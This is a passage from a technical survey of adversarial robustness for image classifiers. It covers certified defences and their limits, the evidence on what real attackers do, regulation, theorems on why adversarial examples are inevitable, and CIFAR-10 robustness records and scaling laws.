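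When a classifier receives its input from a camera or microphone, the attacker may act before that input is digitized. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not control the angle, light or distance at which a car will photograph it. The perturbation set should describe what can happen to the sign, and the proof should account for how the lens and sensor turn those changes into an image. A norm ball around one photograph leaves out most of this variation.

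The training data and the supplier matter even when the weights never change after verification. Someone who tampers with the data can plant a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave when a particular pattern appears in the input. A pattern that changes the input substantially can fall outside the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues list backdoors among the attacks that ordinary certificates do not address. A buyer therefore needs to know where the data and weights came from.

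An update can invalidate the proof. Retraining changes the function, and so does converting the network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs on a phone. A new software library may change only the order in which numbers are added, but the proof may depend on that order. The guarantee should therefore specify the exact weights, preprocessing code, number format and software versions it covers, and the defender should rerun the verification when any of them changes. The guarantee should also specify who may see the certificates, since their radii can help an attacker search for adversarial examples.

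The certification code needs protection as well. Cullen and colleagues describe most of it as research software and recommend a shared, open library whose code and proofs are carefully checked. They point to differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics to limit what they reveal about any one person. Its mathematical guarantees were sound, but researchers later found that implementations could be attacked through rounding or information leaking from the running program.

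### The charge of security theatre

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, meaning a show of protection that does little to stop attackers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Words such as "certified defence" and "guarantee" lead people to expect protection whatever the attacker does.
2. A certificate proves only that the label stays the same within a stated region, and the label may be wrong.
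3. Real attackers can leave that region, for example by rotating an image or using a different norm.
4. A company that believes it has full protection may neglect other security measures.

If all four are true, a company could become easier to attack after adopting certificates, even though every certificate is mathematically correct.

The second and third premises follow from the definition of a certificate. The first and fourth are claims about people, and the evidence for them is weaker. Cullen and colleagues rely mainly on a comparison with differential privacy, where they see a risk that companies will use privacy guarantees as advertising. They identify a danger but do not show how common it is, and they do not describe any company that dropped a useful defence because it had certificates.

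A limited guarantee is still useful because it rules out some attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete improvement is still an improvement, but argue that calling it definitive proof of robustness creates a false sense of safety. They expect this to divert attention from continuing security work and make users and developers complacent.

They also argue that people other than specialists make decisions based on certification results, and will misread them if nobody explains what the guarantee leaves out. This is their response to the objection that today's certificates are for specialists, who understand the limits.

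This reply is a good reason to label certificates carefully, but it does little to show that they shouldn't be used. If the network, its accuracy and all other defences stay the same, proving that some attacks are impossible cannot create new ones. In practice the network often changes because it is trained for certification, which usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. A buyer should weigh the attacks ruled out against those extra errors and the cost of the computation.

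Labels should also explain what a radius means for the task. Cullen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 ball of radius 2 around one example could contain all the other examples in one dataset and none in another. They also ask researchers to report how much memory, how much time and how many processors a method needs, because a company using the method may be short of different resources than the laboratory that developed it.

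### What real attackers do

Guarantees against small-norm perturbations are less useful if real attackers use other methods. In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to build a real-world adversarial attack.

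*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on that finding for intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic. Outsiders usually cannot see such a detector's weights or query it. They also cannot change its input features freely, because the features depend on each other. The most practical attacks on these detectors are simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

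Malware authors can experiment more freely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. This is like a gradient attack that uses random guesses instead of the gradient, and it needs more attempts to find good changes.

Published lists of incidents can make the threat look larger than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, a successful attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.

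This evidence does not rule out gradient attacks in practice. A victim may see only a misclassified file, with no sign of how the attacker made it, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. The evidence also comes largely from computer security, where attackers often have easier options than fooling a classifier.

Nobody seems to have caught an attacker who uses gradients. That matters little for a certificate, but more for the first-order adversary of Mądry and colleagues, which is such an attacker. The harder problem for certificates, raised by Gilmer and colleagues, is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small in a norm. An intruder, for example, can alter the timing of traffic.

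### What laws and standards require

Official texts mention adversarial attacks but do not set a provable target. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the threats and requires measures against them where appropriate. The duties for high-risk systems, postponed in 2026, apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

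Of the six parts of a guarantee, Article 15 specifies the object most clearly, as the whole system rather than just the network. It describes the property only in general terms, as resilience against attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. It does not specify a perturbation set, a limit on the attacker's knowledge or computing power, the share of inputs that must be safe, or a method of proof. A company could comply without any certificate if its other measures were appropriate to the risk.

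The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out how to choose and apply formal methods, such as the verifiers described earlier, to prove that a neural network has a stated robustness property. The user still has to choose the property, the allowed changes, the inputs and the share of them that must pass. Because the standard is about neural networks, a proof that follows it may leave out the camera and preprocessing. If the proof covers every allowed change, the user does not need to set a separate limit on what the attacker knows.

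NIST AI 100-2, which the US standards institute updated in 2025, defines common terms for attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, which helps a designer describe the allowed changes and the attacker. But the guide is voluntary and doesn't require particular values for any of the six parts, so two suppliers could describe their attack models in its terms and promise very different levels of protection.

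## Theoretical arguments that secure classifiers are impossible or costly

A regulator setting a provable target needs to know whether any classifier can meet it. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved that no classifier can meet such a target, or that meeting it requires far more data, accuracy or computation than ordinary classification. How much these proofs matter for real images depends on their assumptions and on which of the three definitions of failure they use.

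### Errors near almost every input

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a random point lies on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, moving only along the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

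On the inner sphere, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly those points whose first coordinate is above some value b. For the errors to make up 1% of the sphere, b must be about 2.33/√n. Most points have a first coordinate near zero, so an attacker only has to move them by about 2.33/√n to reach an error. This distance is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.023 in 10,000.

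The isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a round cap like this one. For any classifier with error rate μ, that distance is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles this limit, from 0.10 to 0.21.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every "concentrated" space, where nearly all inputs lie close to any set that contains at least half of them. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from such a set. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of a misclassified input.

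To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. By the definition of α(b), at most a share α(b) of the space would be further than b from those inputs. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error would be within b of one of those inputs, which is a contradiction. Applying concentration again, to the half near an error, extends the result to almost every input.

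In many standard spaces, α(b) falls as fast as e^(−kb²n) for some constant k, if we scale distances so that the space does not get wider as n grows. The attacker then needs a budget proportional to only 1/√n. For inputs made of n random on/off features, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that switching about 1.17√n features raises the error rate from 1% to 50%, and switching 2.34√n raises it to 99%. With 10,000 features, those numbers are 117 and 234.

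These theorems use the error-region definition, so they do not apply to a classifier that never errs. Gilmer and colleagues built a second network whose design suited the two spheres. With a constant supply of new training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish the two trained versions, because the error rate a classifier needs to avoid the theorem's conclusion shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

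### A version for perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the exception for perfect classifiers. They compare the label of the altered input with the class of the original, which is the corrupted-instance definition. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

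- The classifier gives the label in question, say "truck", to at most half of the cube.
- Truck images are spread out, so that no part of the cube holds them more than U times as densely as an even spread would.

A random truck image is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

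The formula above follows from the proof. The published theorem has a different exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues identify as a misprint (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026).

The reasoning is similar to the sphere argument. The region that the classifier does not label "truck" fills at least half of the cube, so the points within ε of that region fill nearly all of the cube. A truck image is safe only in the small volume that remains, and the share of truck images there is at most U times that volume. If truck images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of them would be misclassified or vulnerable at a distance of 1. For comparison, two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, as for CIFAR-10 images, are about 23 apart.

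The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. For example, a classifier might only check whether one pixel is above or below 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change its answer only if that pixel is within 0.031 of 0.5. If truck images were spread evenly over the cube, this classifier would mislabel 50% of them without an attack and about 53% with one. So no theorem of this kind could guarantee that an attacker can get more than about 53% of images mislabeled at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak here and that better mathematics would not improve it much.

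The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, so it does not apply to a classifier that can refuse to label some points. An attacker may, however, be able to force such a classifier to refuse.

### How spread out real images are

Real images are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. This makes U very large, which weakens the theorem. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the data's probability lies in a very small volume. This is because moving a region's boundary inwards even slightly removes almost all of its volume in high dimensions. For example, reducing the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

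Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for three collections of images. They fitted a box around at least 30,000 images from each class, aligning its sides with the directions in which the images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the box filled on average about e^(−0.80n) of a unit volume at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 × 96 pixels.

With n = 3,072, the smaller of those exponents makes U at least e²⁴⁵⁸, so the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues stays below zero until ε reaches about 28. An attacker can turn any image of this size uniformly grey with a change of at most √3072/2, or about 27.7. The theorem therefore guarantees adversarial examples for these images only at distances where the attacker could erase the picture.

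The volume estimate is rough because each seed class had only 300 original photographs, and the researchers produced the rest by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. New photographs might fall outside the box, which would make U smaller. But U would have to be smaller by many hundreds of powers of ten for the theorem to apply at the distances attackers use.

The networks trained on these collections still became easier to attack as resolution increased. For a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained on the seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.000242 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how geometry interacts with the data or how the networks are designed.

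An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that training is at least part of the cause of networks' fragility. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier then tolerates an ℓ2 change exactly b times as large, which is the same mean squared change per pixel, so the higher resolution alone did not make the problem harder. Ordinary networks nevertheless became more fragile on larger digits, while adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

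The number of dimensions also does not explain why CIFAR-10 is harder to classify robustly than MNIST. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph, but networks were far more robust on the digits. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder because they are more varied, which makes U smaller.

### How much error geometry forces

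In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the error-region argument on real data in a similar way. They looked for a region that contains a chosen share of images and gains as few more as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. A classifier whose errors all fell in that region would be as robust as its error rate allows. For the ℓ∞ norm, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For the ℓ2 norm, they built the region from balls.

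The table compares these regions with trained networks of the time. The networks in the first and third rows are by Mądry and colleagues, and the one in the second is by Schott and colleagues.

| Task | Region: errors without an attack | Region: errors under attack | Network: errors without an attack | Network: errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
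| MNIST, ℓ2 up to 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The network is close to the estimated limit in the first row, but in the other two it makes many more errors under attack than concentration requires. The true limit may be lower than estimated, because the search does not always find the best region. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches over regions with a flat boundary and reports significantly better estimates for image collections.

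These measurements do not prove that a more robust network can be built in practice. The search finds a region where errors would do little harm, but a network would still have to learn to classify inputs correctly everywhere else. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that this might be much harder or even infeasible.

Other work attributes adversarial examples to the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometric argument to the network's random weights, so it does not need the images to be spread out, but it does not cover trained networks. In 2023, Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi studied trained networks with one hidden layer, on data confined to a flat subspace. Training on such data never changes the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace, so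 that part keeps its random starting values. An attacker can exploit those values to change the prediction by moving an input out of the subspace. This helps explain how networks can be fragile on data that fill very little of the input space, and it suggests starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones as a remedy.

### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognize objects in images with far more pixels than a CIFAR-10 photograph, and they sometimes make mistakes. If natural images were concentrated in the sense of the theorems, almost every photograph would be a tiny change away from one that people misread. This does not match experience, so human vision may be a robust classifier for natural images.

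The evidence from human vision is weaker than it looks, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so human vision has faced only weak attacks. Diochnos and colleagues mention an experiment with altered images that may fool people who have little time to look, but the images were confusing enough that "I do not know" would have been a reasonable answer.

If the true label is defined as whatever people see in an image, then people have no error region, and the theorems for imperfect classifiers cannot apply to them. The theorems can still apply to a network trained to imitate people.

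### More examples

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. They used the corrupted-instance definition and an ℓ∞ attacker. In their model, the inputs from each of two classes follow a Gaussian distribution, and the learner has to estimate the centres.

In a simple case, each input has 10,000 numbers. Each number is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, and its sign before the noise is added depends on the label and on a fixed pattern that the learner does not know. The learner takes one labelled example, reverses its signs if the label is −1, and uses the result as weights. For a new input, the weighted sum favours the right label by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so one example is enough for an accuracy above 99.9%.

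But those weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who may change each number by 0.5 can shift the weighted sum by half the total size of the weights, or about 20,000, which reverses almost every decision. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels. The attacker can then shift the sum by only about 7,500, and the error rate under attack falls below 1%.

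Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap grows with the dimension d and that no method avoids it. When the noise grows as d^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d. They also found that the gap disappears when every feature is either +1 or −1, because a learner can undo small changes by rounding each received feature to the nearer value. Rounding pixels helps on MNIST for the same reason.

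In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues proved that adding unlabelled examples closes the gap in the Gaussian model. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to label the others, and then trains for robustness on all of them. Some of the new labels are wrong, but the errors hardly affect an average over many examples. With 500,000 extra photographs, this method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five percentage points over the best earlier results. Other researchers have since added images from generative models. If the generator learned only from the original training set, its images contain no new information about the task, so any gain must come from making better use of the same data.

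Robustness may also require larger networks. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke studied networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise warrants. With N examples of d numbers each, they proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network with p parameters must be at least about

$$\sqrt{Nd/p}.$$

CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 numbers each, so Nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the theorem's constant factors, a network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, while one with 154 million parameters could have a constant of 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes a similar argument for classifiers, about how easily the label changes. Both results assume that the data satisfy a form of isoperimetry, which is close to the assumption behind the geometric theorems. Even if this assumption holds, networks of the required size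 are practical, since the largest network in the 2025 verification competition had 138 million parameters.

### Accuracy against robustness

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a task where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The task has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak ones. A small ℓ∞ attack can make only the weak features misleading. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same task to study several kinds of attack.

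Suppose p is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, with or without an attack. A more accurate classifier has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. Without an attack, they disagree in 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs, where the weak features are then wrong.

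More precisely, if a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 95%, the fraction is 19. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 99.9% can have at most 1.9%.

This result depends on the corrupted-instance definition. After the attack, an input has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Nearly all unaltered inputs that look like this have the label −1, so −1 is the best guess for the input the classifier received. That answer counts as wrong only because the input started as +1. Mahloujifar and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that the trade-off does not contradict the limits from concentration, because the two results use different definitions.

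The trade-off does not seem to be inherent for common image collections. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. On MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.74. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest real image is perfectly accurate and robust at radius ε.

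The MNIST figure also shows that this reply fails at larger radii. The closest two digits are 0.74 apart, so the balls around them do not overlap at a radius of 0.3. They do overlap at 0.4, so no classifier can be robust at both digits. At that same radius, researchers could alter digits until people saw a different one.

For smaller radii, the measurements show that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the images in these collections, but they do not provide a way to achieve both on new images. The nearest-image classifier works only if every image it faces is close to a stored image of the right class, and it is inaccurate on new photographs. Yang and colleagues concluded that real networks lose accuracy because of the training methods and how poorly the resulting robustness generalizes to new images.

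### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Finding a robust classifier could take too long even if one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it. In 2018, Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn constructed a task where this is true for a broad class of learning methods called statistical-query algorithms. These methods use only approximate averages over the data, such as the average gradient of the loss, rather than individual examples. Many common training methods can work this way.

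As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result, an ordinary classifier for such a task can be easy to learn, while no statistical-query algorithm can find a robust one efficiently. Later work replaced this restriction on the learning method with assumptions from cryptography. A simplified construction shows the idea:

1. Every image contains its label twice. One copy is a single pixel that is either black or white.
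2. The other copy is an encrypted message, spread over the rest of the image with an error-correcting code so that small changes cannot destroy it.
3. An ordinary learner discovers the pixel and becomes perfectly accurate. But an attacker who may change a few pixels can reverse that one.
4. A classifier that contains the key can ignore the pixel, decrypt the message and resist the attack. To find this classifier, a learner without the key would have to break the encryption.

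This construction also uses the corrupted-instance definition. Photographs, however, do not have encrypted labels. People recognize a truck by its visible features, so finding those features should not require breaking a cipher. These theorems prove that learning a robust classifier can be infeasible for some tasks, but nobody has proved that image recognition is one of them.

*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes a related result: for any method of training a neural network with a fixed architecture, there are examples where the network is either inaccurate or unstable. The result does not rule out a stable and accurate network with a different architecture, so a designer may be able to avoid the problem by choosing an architecture that suits the task.

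Computational difficulty can also help the defender. In 2019, Sanjam Garg and colleagues constructed a task where adversarial examples exist but an attacker with realistic computing power cannot find them. Every input carries a digital signature that the classifier checks, so an altered input needs a new valid signature. An attacker with unlimited time could find one, but finding it quickly would require breaking the signature scheme. Mądry and colleagues hoped for this kind of security when they compared their first-order attacker to the attackers in cryptography, but the protection in Garg's task rests on a well-studied problem.

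Signatures are of limited use for photographs. A camera could sign its files so that later edits would be detectable, but it would also sign a genuine photograph of a road sign with a misleading sticker on it. Computational difficulty does not always protect the defender either. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an attacker can find the nearby errors efficiently in some of the concentrated spaces discussed above, including spaces of random on/off features.

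### Limits on proofs, not on networks

Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. Conversely, the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary is easy to calculate, but it may be tiny. A theorem about the limits of a proof method therefore does not establish limits on how robust networks can be.

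In 2021, Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval bounds cannot prove. They also proved that there are sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can classify with a robustness proof from interval bounds.

An earlier, positive theorem by the same three researchers shows that for any continuous function and any desired precision, some ReLU network approximates the function to that precision and has almost exact interval bounds. The two results are compatible because in the negative one the requirement may depend on a network that is already fixed, while in the positive one the designer chooses the network to suit the function. The positive theorem does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

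Linear bounds are also limited in how tight they can be. Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that many fast verifiers solve, exactly or approximately, the same simplified problem, in which each ReLU is relaxed separately. They spent more than 22 processor-years solving this problem exactly for a range of networks. The results were only slightly better than those of the fast verifiers, and a large gap to the PGD results remained, which more computation within this approach would not have closed. Branch and bound avoids this limit by splitting the ReLUs into cases, but the computation required can grow exponentially.

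Randomized smoothing is poorly suited to certifying ℓ∞ robustness in high dimensions. In d dimensions, a certificate with ℓ2 radius R is only guaranteed to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. The table shows what certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way would require.

| Images | Numbers per image | ℓ2 radius needed | Noise needed if 90% of votes agree | Noise needed if all of 100,000 votes agree |
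|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 12.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

The noise levels are standard deviations on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even the smallest level for ImageNet is three times the difference between black and white.

In 2020, several groups proved that the problem affects every noise distribution, or broad families of them. Avrim Blum and colleagues, for example, showed that for almost all pixels, the standard deviation of the noise must grow in proportion to ε√d. Their theorem assumes that the certificate has to hold for every possible base classifier, which is true of the standard method because it uses only the share of votes. A proof that used more information about the base classifier could avoid the limit. Even without such a proof, the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond its certificate.

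High resolution is less of an obstacle than the √d in the formula suggests. Cohen and colleagues noted that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable. If every pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, averaging each block reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of b. The defender can therefore add b times as much noise, which makes the certified ℓ2 radius b times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of b, dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives the same certified ℓ∞ radius as before.

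## How robust networks have become, and whether secure ones are within reach

No theorem rules out a robust classifier for photographs, so whether one is within reach is an empirical question. Since 2017, most researchers have measured progress by accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the model's weights and may change every pixel value by up to 8/255.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2017

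| Year | Main change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances accuracy against stability | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger networks, with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
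| 2024 | 300 million generated images, and a better balance between network size and data | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first row shows the result for the network of Mądry and colleagues under PGD, and the other rows show results under AutoAttack, a slightly stronger attack. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced the new loss in 2019, and Yair Carmon and colleagues added the photographs the same year. Sven Gowal and colleagues set the record in 2020, and Zekai Wang and colleagues set the one in 2023. The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues.

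Over these seven years, the share of images on which the attacker succeeds fell from 54% to 26%, but 20 percentage points of that drop came in the first three years and only 8 in the next four.

The 2024 record probably still stands. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues called it the current state of the art for empirical robustness. MeanSparse's developers applied their defence, which simplifies a network's internal signals, to the 2024 network and reported 75.28% under AutoAttack. That figure is probably too high, because AutoAttack overstated MeanSparse's robustness on other networks.

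Robust networks still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 82% to 94% for this attack model, compared with 99.44% for its ordinarily trained reference network. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, but a substantial gap remained when the benchmark compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design.

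### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson's team wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had used enough computation. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, ranging from poor to very good, and each network saw each image only once. The team then fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images, of which the simplest is

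$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. All the constants are fitted to the training runs.

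The formula implied that the 2023 record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. With more computation, they reached 73.71%.

The longer-range prediction is much less encouraging. Under the formula, robust accuracy at sorting tiny images into ten categories would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹, about a billion times less. According to the fit, extra computation is best used by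 increasing the network and the data at about the same rate. At 10³⁰ operations, this would mean roughly ten trillion parameters and ten trillion images.

The plateau is an extrapolation across nine powers of ten, so its exact height is uncertain. It also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them. A better method would follow a different curve, and several of the gains in the table came from changing the method or the data. The evidence that the current approach will fall short is stronger than the evidence that 90% is the limit. A smaller 2023 study by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

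### Images that fool people too

To find out what might cause the plateau, Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. The people then labelled the unaltered images.

On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted plateau.

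The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. An image was invalid if fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that most of the raters and the network mistook for the same wrong object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, so the attacker still succeeds on about a fifth of the rest.

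The study was small, and all three participants were on the research team. AutoAttack generated the images to fool the network, so the 90% does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. The close match with the plateau may be partly a coincidence, because attacks on a different network would produce different invalid images.

Neither the formula nor the human study proves the claim in the team's abstract that perfect robustness is "impossible". The distances that Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured imply that some function keeps the original label throughout the ball around every CIFAR-10 training image. The human study suggests that such a function would sometimes contradict what people see.

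If the estimate of 727 invalid images is about right, a target of 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 requires the network to give the "wrong" answer, by human judgement, on at least 7% of CIFAR-10 images. MNIST digits have the same problem at a radius of 0.4, but most researchers had considered 8/255 safe for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's team suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark after people have identified them. This makes the score fairer, but it can't be part of a proof, because the list of invalid images depends on human judgement and on which network the attacker was trying to fool.

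### Certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm

Certified accuracy has grown at very different rates depending on the norm and the radius. For ordinary ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, it has barely risen against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists the best published results. A 2021 version of plain interval training certified 34.97% of the test images, and the best ReLU network of 2026 certified 35.52%.

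SortNet, a 2022 network whose units sort their inputs, did better, at 40.39%. In 2024, Thomas Altstidl and colleagues used generated images to raise the record by 1.39 points, to about 42%. The empirical record for the same images, norm and radius is 73.7%.

At the smaller radius of 2/255, the gain has been larger. Certified accuracy rose from 56.18% with interval training to 64.60% with De Palma's network, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68% to 82%. De Palma, like Melis and colleagues, trained the network partly to match an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma's network matched the teacher's internal signals just before the last layer, which worked better than matching the final scores. At 8/255, using the teacher improved accuracy on unaltered images by about a percentage point but made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

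These figures may be slightly too high, because De Palma, like most researchers in this area, chose the training settings using the test images.

### Certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm

Progress has been faster for small ℓ2 changes. In 2021, the globally robust network of Leino and colleagues reached 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. By January 2026, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) had raised the figure for networks with Lipschitz bounds to 81.7%, using a network designed to scale to much larger sizes than its predecessors.

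A layer that only rotates its input keeps all distances the same, but after an ordinary training step its weights would no longer form a rotation. Earlier designs recalculated a rotation from other numbers at every step, which was slow. LipNeXt multiplies the current rotation by a very small one, which gives another rotation. It approximates the small rotation with the first few terms of a series, then removes the accumulated error after every pass through the data by replacing each weight matrix with the nearest exact rotation.

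The network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on one channel and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing the signs. LipNeXt therefore just shifts some of its signals by one position in each direction.

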